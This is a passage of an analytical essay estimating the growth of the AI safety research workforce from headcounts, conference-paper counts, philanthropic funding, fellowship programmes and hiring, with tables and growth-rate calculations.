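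Omitting closed organisations causes an error in the other direction, because it makes the field look too small in the past and its growth too fast. The 2025 table includes three groups that closed in 2024 but none that closed earlier, and at least one company from the 2022 list, Encultured AI, is missing altogether. The groups known to be missing are tiny, so this error is probably minor. The table also doesn't show when a safety team shrank inside a surviving company. It lists 15 people at OpenAI for every year since 2016, although McAleese counted 20 there in 2022.

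The growth rate depends heavily on which 2022 figure is used. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* gives three estimates of the technical workforce for that year. Staff listings in the AI Watch database gave 196 FTEs, an adaptation of an earlier estimate that allowed for relevant work in universities gave 580, and McAleese's count with small changes gave 267. Measured against 620 in 2025, these imply annual growth of 47%, 2% and 32%. The 2% isn't a serious estimate of growth, since the 580 includes academics whom the 2025 table leaves out, but a modeller who took both numbers from their summaries could not know that.

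The same work led 80,000 Hours to raise its combined figure for technical and non-technical staff from 300 to 400 in December 2022. 80,000 Hours described this as an improved estimate, not a notable change in the number of researchers. A reader who saw the two figures on different dates could easily mistake the correction for 33% growth in a year. The later 80,000 Hours figure of a few thousand has a wider scope, so it does not belong in the same series either.

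The training programme MATS provides a growth rate that doesn't come from these lists. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025), Ryan Kidd reports that the number of researchers MATS deploys is growing by 25% a year, while applications are growing by 80% from would-be fellows and 120% from would-be mentors. One programme may not be typical of the field, but the gap suggests that growth in applications, which is easy to observe, would be a poor measure of growth in the workforce. Published papers have also multiplied far faster than any of these headcounts. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025.

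### The one forecast that can be checked

McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025. He counted 604 in the corrected table, so the forecast was about 20% too low. This is the only test of a headcount forecast in his work, and it looks fairly reassuring.

This is a weak test of the forecast, mainly because the result depends on what counts as technical safety research. Removing the evaluation, security and forecasting groups from the count of 620 gives a 2025 total of 494, which matches the forecast almost exactly. If the 80 independent researchers and students left out of the 620 are included instead, the total is 700 and the forecast is 31% too low. The same person also made the forecast and both counts, and his 2025 count used a longer list and a wider scope than he had in mind when he made the forecast.

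The missed forecast is also weak evidence about the growth rate. At 28% a year, a forecast of 484 implies a starting point of about 231 in 2022, lower than McAleese's own count of 277. Starting from 277 would have produced 581, only 4% below the corrected total, so the starting level could account for the entire error. Three years is also too short to distinguish between plausible rates. Starting from 231 people, 21% annual growth leads to 409 and 35% leads to 568, a smaller difference than the one created by changing the definition.

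The 2022 projections weren't consistent with each other either. In one place McAleese expected the field to grow from about 200 people to 1,000 by 2028, which requires growth of 31% a year. In another he expected growth from about 300 to 1,000 by 2030, which requires only 16% a year. A count in 2028 or later would test the projections much better than the 2025 count did, if it used the 2022 definition.

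### Do the upward revisions mean that people are missing?

The reader who thought that the 2025 count was 50% to 100% too low had compared McAleese's two graphs. The first showed fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, and the second showed more than 100 for the same year. The reader suggested that each time McAleese updates his list, he notices people who have been working on safety for years, so the size of past revisions indicates how many people the present count is missing.

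McAleese gave two other reasons for the revisions. He had included more organisations, which was part of the reader's point, and he had switched from the straight-line rule to the constant rule, which raises the count for every earlier year but not for the present.

The switch explains the whole revision for 2016. The 2025 table gives 108 FTEs for that year under the constant rule and 26 under the straight-line rule. The founding dates and staff numbers that McAleese published in 2022 give 25 under the straight-line rule, so the two lists differ by only one FTE when the same rule is used. An undercount calibrated to the jump from under 50 to over 100 therefore measures how much the rules differ.

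The reader's worry still holds, but in a weaker form. The 143 FTEs at older organisations left out of the 2022 list are late additions of the kind the reader described. The full 2022 count was 277, so McAleese seems to have missed at most about half as many people as he found. The true figure is probably much lower, because many of these organisations were smaller in 2022 and some are included only because of the wider scope. The 2025 count may have similar omissions.

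Missing the same share of people in both years would not change the growth rate. If both counts were too low by a third, correcting them would multiply each by 1.5 and leave growth at 31%. Correcting only the later count would raise it from 620 to 930 while the earlier one stayed at 277, and growth would appear to be 50%. Any adjustment for missing people should therefore apply to both counts, unless there is evidence that the earlier list was more complete.

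### Choosing a rate

For a projection that starts in 2025, 25% a year is a reasonable central rate. It is close to the 26% from the rounded counts and lies between the fitted 21% and the 31% from the unrounded counts. It also matches the rate at MATS, though a single programme is weak evidence. A sensible low case is 15%, in case the recent slowdown is real, and a sensible high case is 35%, in case the lists have missed some hiring.

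| Purpose | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the long-run trend since 2010 | 21% | 3.6 years |
| Filling in the years between the 2022 and 2025 counts | 26–31% | 2.6–3.0 years |
| Describing the expansion from 2020 to 2025 | 32–65% | 1.4–2.5 years |
| Projecting forward from 2025 | 25% (15–35%) | 3.1 years (2.3–5.0) |

The growth rates for 2020 to 2025 shouldn't go into a forecast, because the field started so small that a handful of new organisations could double its size. At 55% a year, 620 researchers would become about 50,000 in ten years, compared with about 5,800 at 25%.

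Growth in AI safety should be compared with growth in the rest of the AI industry over the same years. One reader compared McAleese's 21% with growth of perhaps 30% to 40% a year in research on making AI more capable, and concluded that safety was growing more slowly. But the 21% is an average since 2010, while much of the reader's evidence for the industry was from after 2021. From 2021 to 2025, the constant rule gives 24% a year for safety. OpenAI's total staff grew tenfold over roughly the same period, or 78% a year, so the reader's conclusion may still be right.

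## Checking the counts against published papers

The headcounts and the growth rates derived from them both depend on McAleese's lists of organisations, so a modeller can't use either to detect researchers missing from the lists. Published papers provide a better test because they are recorded independently of those lists. Conferences keep complete records, so a modeller can classify the papers of 2020 and 2025 by the same rule, whereas nobody can go back and count the staff of 2020.

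Growth in headcount can be fairly compared with growth in published papers only if the venues and the definition of safety research stay fixed and both growth rates cover the same years. Papers also lag behind the work, since much of the research presented at a conference in spring 2026 dates from 2025. The number of papers can grow for reasons other than new researchers, so a modeller has to examine those reasons before using papers to correct a headcount.

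### Two narrow counts

A classification released in July 2026 covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: AI safety; ethics and fairness; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; or general capabilities. It then sorted the safety papers into 17 subfields, such as interpretability and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

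| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The classification's compilers warn that it misses rejected papers, workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which make up a large part of safety work. They also say the boundary between safety and the neighbouring classes is fuzzy.

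The other narrow count comes from *Whose Safety?*, which found 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. It covers ten venues: the same three conferences, a fourth general AI conference, three on language processing and three on ethics. It counts research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse and loss of control. A language model first selected 3,172 candidates from all six years, and a second pass removed those in which safety was only a side note, leaving 2,182.

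The annual growth rates from 2020 to 2025 are similar:

- three conferences: (744 / 26)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 96%
- ten venues: (1,282 / 34)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 107%

The extra venues explain nearly all of the difference in the 2025 totals. If safety papers made up 6.1% of all 20,160 papers at the ten venues, as they did at the three conferences, there would be about 1,220 of them. Differences in definition matter more for the 2020 counts. The share of safety papers that year is lower at the ten venues (0.5%) than at the three conferences (0.7%), perhaps because the second pass removed borderline papers. Because there were so few safety papers in 2020, small changes in definition affect the growth rate. Ten more at the three conferences that year would reduce the growth rate from 96% to 83%.

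Both series also jump by a factor of about 3.6 or 3.7 between 2023 and 2024. The two classifications use almost the same four classes and models from the same company, DeepSeek, so they may share errors, which makes their agreement less reassuring. *Whose Safety?* repeated its classification on a sample of papers with a Google model. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics research 98% of the time, but on whether that concern was central only 85% of the time. Errors of this size are far too small to explain the jump, though the exact totals are less certain.

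### Two broad counts

The Emerging Technology Observatory uses a much wider definition. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. Output grew by 312% over the period, or about 33% a year (4.12^(1/5) − 1).

ETO defines safety research as work to ensure that AI systems do their intended jobs in real conditions with few harmful side effects. This includes alignment, but also explainability, bias, and robustness to noisy data. Staff labelled a sample of articles, and ETO used these labels to develop a classifier for the rest. The rules that generated the classifier's training labels used keywords and other clues, including the year of publication. If the classifier learned that recent articles are more likely to concern safety, part of the measured growth is an artifact of the method.

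In 2026, ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* moved the window to 2019–2024. The new tables list 11,829 safety articles with American authors, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. The same calculation gives about 1.85 million articles for AI research as a whole, so the safety share is now roughly 3%. By ETO's count, safety articles grew over five years by 66% in the United States (about 11% a year), 365% in China (about 36% a year) and 1,481% in India (about 74% a year).

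The rise from 45,000 to 56,000 isn't a growth rate, because the two windows share five years and ETO revised its data on authors' affiliations between the two counts. The American share fell from 30% to 21%, far more than replacing one year of articles with another could explain.

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched for safety keywords in papers at the same three machine learning conferences and at leading language processing conferences. They found about 600 safety papers in 2022 and over 2,000 in 2025. Their keywords cover hate speech, discrimination and factual errors as well as malicious use, so safety papers already made up 9% of the total in 2022 and only 12% in 2025.

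| Measure | Period | Annual growth | Annual growth in share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount, reconstructed | 2020–2025 | 32–65% | – |
| Headcount, two published counts | 2022–2025 | 26–31% | – |
| Three conferences, narrow | 2020–2025 | 96% | 54% |
| Three conferences, narrow | 2022–2025 | 149% | 85% |
| *Whose Safety?*, narrow | 2020–2025 | 107% | 67% |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard, broad | 2022–2025 | about 49% | about 10% |
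| ETO, broad | 2018–2023 | 33% | – |

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* fits a growth rate of 21% a year, which is lower than the growth in papers on any of these measures. ETO's 33% falls within the range for the reconstructed headcount, although ETO measures a different body of work. A modeller who wanted papers to confirm a headcount could therefore choose a definition of which papers count that did so.

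### Why papers multiplied faster than people

AI conferences themselves have grown. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, an increase of 26% a year. *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (2025) describes an almost exponential rise in AI publications, to 21,400 in 2024. At the three conferences in the July classification, the number of accepted papers grew by 27% a year from 2020 to 2025. If these conferences had stayed at their 2020 size, with safety papers making up the same share as they did in 2025, they would have accepted about 223 safety papers that year instead of 744.

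Using the share instead of the count removes this effect, and for 2020 to 2025 it brings the narrow measures close to the top of the headcount range. But it may remove too much, because conferences grow partly when new researchers enter AI, and some of them work on safety. Even the share has grown much faster than the published headcounts since 2022, by 85% a year compared with about 30%. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) grouped AI papers by meaning, without starting from safety keywords, and found that safety and robustness had the steepest growth curves among the topics.

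Higher output per person is a weaker explanation. If the workforce grew by 31% a year after 2022 while its papers grew by 149%, output per researcher must have risen by 90% a year. *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* (2019) found that total publications in the field grew by 9.3% a year, while output per author grew by less than 2%, and that this smaller growth came mostly from increased collaboration. When credit for each paper was divided among its authors, output per person fell. AI tools may have made researchers more productive since then, but they are very unlikely to have raised output by 90% a year.

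Relabelling explains more of the gap. Researchers have long studied how to fool image classifiers with small changes to a picture. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, report that this field has shifted towards large language models. *Whose Safety?* counts attacks on narrow vision models as reliability research and attacks on language models as safety, so someone who moved from one to the other added a safety paper to the count without changing fields. This would explain why the narrow counts grew so much faster than Chalkidis and Søgaard's keyword count.

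The mix of topics in *Whose Safety?* gives a rough idea of how much relabelling could matter. Research on attacks, defences, alignment training and risk evaluations rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, or from about 6 papers to about 770. The number of other safety papers still grew from about 28 to about 513, or 79% a year. Some of these are on interpretability, where older work on explaining models could also have been relabelled as safety. Relabelling therefore inflates the growth but is unlikely to account for most of it.

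### Researchers outside the safety organisations

The July classification also covers the papers' links to safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Its compilers searched the affiliations and acknowledgements in the full texts for a list of these names, and had a language model check each match. They found a link for 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, and for 150 (16%) of the 954 from 2026 whose text they could retrieve.

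Nine papers are too few to give a reliable starting share, but the later years also show a decline. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers from all years have a connection. Excluding 2026, the count is about 450 of some 1,330, or a third. The compilers estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%.

From 2019 to 2026, the number of papers connected to the safety organisations grew by about 63% a year, while the number without a connection grew by about 113% a year. This is consistent with the claim by McAleese's critic at the Center for Human-Compatible AI that a great deal of safety research happens in places that a list of safety organisations leaves out.

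A headcount limited to those organisations can therefore be accurate for them and still miss most of the people publishing on safety. Scaling it up by the number of papers would be unreliable. If 620 FTEs produced 150 papers, 954 papers would imply nearly 4,000 FTEs, but only if everyone published at the same rate, and safety organisations put much of their work in reports, preprints and blog posts. The 150 papers come to only about one for every four FTEs on McAleese's list, and some of them are by funded academics who aren't on it.

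Many outside authors also spend little time on safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, identified 9,634 authors at twelve venues from 2020 to 2025 who had written on safety but not on ethics. Only 1,233 had two or more papers in the data. The other 87% include students at the start of their careers and specialists in other subjects who contributed to one project. Counting them all as full-time researchers would greatly overstate the workforce, but excluding them all would leave out some safety work.

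That study also defines safety broadly. *Whose Safety?* checked 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, and only 27% met its narrower definition. Another 31% were reliability research, and 32% were general machine learning papers, some of which used safety terms in another sense.

### Why a jailbreak paper may add little

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give answers its developer trained it to refuse. A paper that finds a new jailbreak belongs under safety in both narrow counts. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Rando argues that such papers are turning into a benchmark competition instead of helping people understand the security of language models, and encourages researchers to look for new kinds of vulnerability.

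A catastrophe model counts each researcher-year as progress towards aligning systems more capable than humans. A paper that shows yet another way to get forbidden instructions from a current chatbot may contribute almost nothing to that, particularly if the developer soon blocks the method. Such a jailbreak paper can still be valuable if it reveals a weakness that better training won't remove, or if the catastrophe model includes harm from people misusing AI. But a modeller who gives every jailbreak paper full credit will overestimate how fast useful effort is growing. Red-teaming, which includes much of this work, accounts for 19% of the papers in *Whose Safety?*.

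Work that is explicitly about catastrophe is much rarer. *Whose Safety?* found 28 papers, 1.3% of the total, on four such topics: scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risk, and control, which means limiting the damage a model could do if it worked against its developers. The July classification includes 101 papers on the same topics, or 4.3%, though it also covers 2026. These shares probably understate the research being done, because much of it appears outside conferences. An interpretability paper might also help prevent a catastrophe without mentioning one in its abstract.

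Relevance is an even bigger problem for broad counts like ETO's. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers found through searches in November 2023. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, including whether an AI agent would accept correction. They argue that the field should welcome all of this work, and they may well be right about who belongs to it. But a response function needs a narrower count, because making a medical classifier less sensitive to blurred scans can save lives without lowering the risk that a superintelligence escapes control.

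Nobody seems to have measured relevance conclusively. The July classification's compilers considered scoring papers for relevance to existential risk, but found that language models judged this poorly and that people sometimes disagreed.

### What papers can and cannot correct

Papers are most useful for finding gaps in a list of organisations. In ETO's tables for 2019–2024, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences rank second and third in the world for safety articles, and 12% of articles have a Chinese author. McAleese's technical list includes only one Chinese group, which accounts for 10 of the list's 620 FTEs. ETO's definition is too broad to show how many people are missing, but a compiler could identify researchers at such institutions who publish repeatedly on alignment and ask how much of their time they spend on it.

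A modeller can also add outside researchers as a separate term instead of scaling up the whole headcount:

outside FTEs = outside papers per year × researcher-years per paper × share of the work that is relevant

The 2026 data contain 804 safety papers without a tracked connection. These represent about 200 FTEs if each paper took half a researcher-year and half the work was relevant, or 804 if each took a full year and all of it was relevant. Nobody has measured the time per paper or the relevant share, and the count excludes NeurIPS and everything published elsewhere. Even the lower figure would raise McAleese's 620 by about a third.

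The entries for AI companies are harder to correct this way. In the July classification, Google DeepMind appears on 107 safety papers across all years, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. McAleese's 2025 table gives Anthropic 40 FTEs, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. This is some further evidence that OpenAI's entry is too low, but the papers go back to 2019, before Anthropic existed, and include work by people who have since left. Companies also choose to publish only some of their alignment work.

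A projection also shouldn't use the growth rate of papers in place of the growth rate of researchers. If the share of safety papers at the three conferences kept growing by 54% a year, it would pass 100% in 2032. The paper counts are a good reason to doubt that an organisation count captures all the recent growth, and to test a rate above the central 25%, but they don't justify assuming that the number of alignment researchers doubles every year.

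## What the growth has depended on: money, training and employers

A projection that adds 25% a year to about 600 researchers depends on funding, training and hiring all keeping up. Recently, donations have risen several times faster than any published headcount, and training programmes train far more people than employers seem to hire. Experienced researchers are probably the scarcest input now.

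### Philanthropic money since 2020

The largest donor to AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. By October 2022 it had spent about $157 million in total on AI-related work. Another early donor is the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which began in 2019 with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

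In the table below, Coefficient Giving's figures from 2024 onwards come from its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The SFF figures and the other amounts for 2025 and 2026 come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). SFF's totals include some grants for other causes.

| Year | Coefficient Giving | SFF | Other large amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | – | nearly $20m from two cryptocurrency donors to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
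| 2022 | – | – | about $32m from the FTX Future Fund |
| 2023 | about $46m | $33m | – |
| 2024 | $168m | $41m | – |
| 2025 | $351m | $35m | $60m from Longview Philanthropy, $30m from Macroscopic |
| 2026 | over $1bn expected | $64m | $250m expected from the OpenAI Foundation, $200m from Longview, $100m each from Macroscopic and Astralis |

The jump from $46 million to $168 million is partly due to a change of source. The 2023 figure comes from a public database of grants, while the later ones come from Coefficient and include security work and fieldbuilding (training, events and other support for newcomers). The database is incomplete. A comment on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) suggests it was missing as much as half of Coefficient's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. According to Manifund, it also omits Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million to a new alignment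 organisation called Resolution.

Coefficient's own figures imply growth of 109% from 2024 to 2025 and about 185% from 2025 to 2026. Spending will rise more smoothly, because donors often commit several years of money at once. For example, Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might work against their developers, will receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI will receive $68 million over three years.

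Manifund's table adds up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, though some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. The 2026 estimates are also uncertain. In the summer, an earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) put Longview at $350 million and SFF at $30 million. On the November figures, Coefficient's share falls from 72% to 54%, so the field still depends on it heavily, though less than before. In the July classification of conference papers, 120 safety papers acknowledged Open Philanthropy, while 10 acknowledged the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, which announced in August 2026 that it was closing.

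Coefficient has begun to raise money from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that these donors supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed to all causes in 2025.

This money could pay for many more researchers than have been counted. An employee costs an organisation roughly twice their salary, so $500,000 a year is a reasonable guess for a well-paid researcher. At that rate, $1 billion would pay for 2,000 researcher-years, more than three times the 620 FTEs in the 2025 count. But much of the money will go on other things. Epoch AI, for example, works mostly on forecasting and economics, which adds little to alignment research. Computing also takes a large share. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, lists a computing budget of $2,000 a week for each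 MATS fellow, compared with a living stipend of $1,250. Coefficient also encourages the organisations it supports to ask for more computing and higher salaries, so the cost of each researcher is probably rising. For these reasons, the growth rate of donations is a poor substitute for the growth rate of the workforce in a model.

### The fortune that disappeared with FTX

In October 2022 a group of researchers published a model of how fast donors should spend their money on AI safety. To estimate the money available, they started with Forbes's estimates of the personal wealth of Moskovitz ($8.2 billion) and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX ($17 billion). Another $7.1 billion from other donors in the effective altruism movement brought the total to $32.3 billion. They assumed roughly 15% of this would go to AI risk, which they rounded to at least $4 billion.

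FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Bankman-Fried's wealth had made up 53% of the total, and without it the 15% comes to $2.3 billion instead of $4.8 billion. The researchers also overestimated the growth rate. They thought that the movement's capital had grown by 21% a year since 2015, when it stood at $10 billion, but their figures work out at about 18% a year over seven years, or 6% without Bankman-Fried's fortune.

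The original 90% range for the money available, $1 billion to $15 billion, still included the corrected figure, but anyone who copied only the central estimate would have been wrong by half within weeks.

The collapse also ended the FTX Future Fund, which had opened that February and given about $32 million to AI safety by August. Many people who received grants after 11 August had to return the money. Even so, the number of researchers grew by 26–31% a year between the 2022 and 2025 counts. One reason may be that donors were spending at most 3% of their capital on AI risk each year, by the researchers' own estimate. Most of the lost money was for later years, and other donors were able to keep giving.

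### Anthropic's shares

Donors' hopes now depend on the share price of another company, Anthropic, which sold shares to the public at $83 in November 2026, valuing it at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes possible sources of the charitable money. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion. The seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but the company describes these pledges in its filing as voluntary and revocable.

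Four weeks earlier, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) had valued the same pledge using the last private share price. The founders hadn't promised anything more in the meantime, so the 40% increase came entirely from the new valuation, and a fall in the share price could reverse it just as quickly.

Little of this money can fund researchers before mid-2027. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. The founders may have to wait until November. Some employees will put shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that don't have to pay out a minimum amount each year. Anthropic has announced no timetable for its own fund.

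Not all of the money will go to AI safety, either. Pollard describes charities in fields from global health to animal welfare that hope for a share. One observer guesses that 17% of the founders' equity will pay for good AI safety work, but warns readers not to rely on the number. The founders' stake was worth about $140 billion at the offer price, so 17% would be about $24 billion, enough for 24 years of giving at the rate Coefficient expects for 2026. Even if the guess is several times too high, money would not be what limits the field.

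Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy for all causes, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The article argues that funding for independent scrutiny of AI companies will then rise and fall with the value of those companies.

Because donations depend partly on AI progress, the research workforce's growth rate is linked to the arrival date of dangerous AI, though modellers usually set the two separately. If AI progress disappoints investors, donations will probably shrink, but dangerous AI will probably also arrive later. If progress is very fast, donors will be rich, but much of their money may come too late to train anyone. A model that draws the two inputs independently will miss both cases.

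### Governments and company budgets

The British government announced £100 million in April 2023 for a taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. The institute employs many researchers and runs the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers that opened in 2025. It reports awarding over £27 million to more than 60 projects in the first round, an average of around £450,000 each.

Some of that money is private. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and that other companies and charities also contributed. In the United States, the National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research across 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. A modeller who adds these programmes to a table of donors will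 count some money twice.

AI companies pay for alignment research mainly through salaries and computing, and they don't seem to publish a separate budget for it. One estimate from around 2023, based on the size of each safety team and the cost of its staff, came to $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million) for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture. The same method applied to Olson's 2026 tally of 373 safety staff, at $600,000 each, gives about $224 million. Much of that sevenfold increase comes from Olson's wider definition of safety work. The method probably underestimates spending on computing, which is large at companies that train their own models.

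### From fellowships to jobs

Most newcomers from outside the companies enter through short research fellowships. Larkin's map of the main programmes includes a bootcamp of four to five weeks, the 12-week MATS programme and a five-month fellowship at Constellation in Berkeley. Selective full-time programmes accept around 3–10% of applicants, and Anthropic's fellowship accepted about 1.6% of more than 2,000.

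With so many applicants, training programmes could expand quickly if they had the staff, and some are trying. Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups, has raised $50 million from Coefficient for two years. But the number of fellows says little about the number of researchers a year later. MATS reports that 80% of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. It is tempting to apply that rate to the 2,000 to 2,500 people expected to finish technical fellowships in 2026:

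| Step | People |
|---|---|
| Fellows finishing in 2026 (middle of the range) | 2,250 |
| Of these, 80% stay in AI safety | 1,800 |
| Minus people counted twice (assumed to be one in five) | −360 |
| Minus current researchers who leave (assumed to be 10% of 620) | −62 |
| **Net increase** | **1,378** |

Growth of 21% on a base of 620 is an increase of 130. The calculation gives an increase more than ten times as large, which would more than triple the field in one year. The assumptions about how many people leave and how many are counted twice are guesses, but no plausible values would make the two figures agree.

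The 80% figure is the most doubtful step. MATS is among the most prestigious programmes, and a short remote course probably places far fewer people. Working on AI safety can also mean policy, operations or running a training programme, none of which adds a technical researcher. Some fellows already have a safety job or are halfway through a doctorate, and others go from one fellowship to the next, so the same person may finish two in a year. A summary covering several other programmes also gave a figure of about 80%, but its author gave reasons to distrust it.

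A headcount includes fellows whether or not they would have entered the field without the programme, but the difference matters to a donor who wants to know what the programme achieved.

To grow by 130 after losing 62 people, the field needs 192 new full-time researchers. If one fellow in five is a duplicate, about one in nine of the remaining 1,800 would have to find a technical research job and keep it. Even growth of 35% would need only about one in six. These figures leave out people who enter by other routes, such as engineers whom the companies hire directly. A shortage of trained beginners is therefore unlikely to hold growth below 25% in the next few years.

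### Too few people to supervise them

Employers have plenty of applicants but few who can work independently. In interviews with a member of MATS's staff, hiring managers said that they have too few experienced researchers to supervise newcomers, so they are extremely selective. Improvements in AI are making the problem worse by shifting demand towards senior people. Research managers, who guide other people's projects, are especially hard to find.

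An experiment with outside contractors ran into the same shortage. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) searched 403 consulting firms for machine learning researchers and estimated that the firms employ about 1,100, with an 80% interval of roughly 250 to 3,200. Eight companies then attempted a three-day technical safety task, and five earned at least a conditional recommendation. In principle, donors could hire a workforce larger than the 2025 count without training anyone. But even the most capable consultancies preferred to have someone from outside, such as a senior alignment researcher, set the research goals.

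Grantmakers are also scarce. A spring 2026 estimate put the number working on AI safety worldwide at 30 to 60. According to Manifund's more recent digest, Coefficient's AI-focused grant teams alone have 43 people, so $1 billion would be about $23 million per person. Coefficient says staff time is its main constraint. It now usually requires active approval from only one person besides the grant's investigator, and it approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. Faster decisions will speed up growth but leave less time to notice weak projects.

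New organisations need founders and managers too. Recently founded groups account for more than half of the growth in McAleese's list since 2022, so fewer new groups would probably mean slower growth. Many technical researchers don't want to run an organisation, and a nonprofit without a good head of operations may be unable to hire the researchers it can afford. In September 2026 Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Nobody has good data on how many suitable founders exist.

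These shortages slow growth but don't limit it permanently, because some of today's beginners will supervise others in a few years. The delay matters most if dangerous AI arrives soon. A fellow who starts in 2027 and needs four years to become a capable supervisor can't train anyone before 2031.

### Hiring and departures

Money and training add to the headcount only if employers hire the researchers and keep them. OpenAI launched its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and disbanded it in May 2024 after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, moved to Anthropic to do similar work. Such a move leaves the field's total headcount unchanged, so the total doesn't reflect the lost time and abandoned projects.

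The same caution applies to new organisations, because a modeller who adds up hiring announcements without subtracting the people who left other safety jobs will overestimate growth. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was previously chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute. Berger says that government institutes in Britain and the United States have struggled to keep their staff, and Coefficient hopes that some employees of the leading AI companies will leave to start their own projects. These moves may well be good for the research, even if they add fewer people to the field than the announcements suggest.

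Employers can also stop growing while donors are still willing to pay. Oxford University's philosophy faculty froze hiring and fundraising at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2020, and the institute closed in 2024.

### The capabilities workforce

AI companies have grown much faster than the safety field.

| Date | OpenAI staff | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 300 | – |
| Around 2023 | 1,268 | 164 |
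| 2025 | about 3,000 | about 2,000 |
| March 2026 | about 4,500 | – |
| End of 2026 (planned) | about 8,000 | – |

OpenAI's staff grew fifteenfold between 2021 and March 2026, or about 72% a year. The company plans to grow its staff by another 78% by December, according to *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026), which relies on a newspaper report with unnamed sources.

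Company headcounts exaggerate the growth of research on making AI more capable, since many of the new employees work in sales and product development. From 2022 to 2025, the number of papers outside the safety class at the three conferences in the July classification grew by 32% a year, while McAleese's counts of safety researchers grew by 26–31% a year. The number of papers can grow faster than the number of researchers, so the safety field may have kept pace with machine learning research as a whole while falling behind the leading companies.

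OpenAI's plans show how much a single employer could matter. Olson estimates that OpenAI has roughly 200 safety staff, about 4.4% of its 4,500 employees. To keep that share at 8,000 employees, OpenAI would need about 356 safety staff, an increase of 156. That is more than the 130 people that 21% growth would add to the entire field, although Olson's count uses a wider definition of safety staff. If OpenAI kept its 200 safety staff but hired only for other work, their share would fall to 2.5%.

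If a catastrophe model's response function uses only the total amount of alignment work, the model can leave out the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers. The capabilities workforce still affects the risk estimate, because more people building AI may bring its arrival forward. Companies also compete with nonprofits for the same engineers, which pushes up salaries and reduces the number of researchers a donation can pay for.

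### Growth that levels off

An exponential projection has no upper limit. The usual alternative is the logistic curve, the S-curve that a reader suggested for McAleese's data. Its formula is

N(t) = K / (1 + ((K − N(0)) / N(0)) × e^(−rt))

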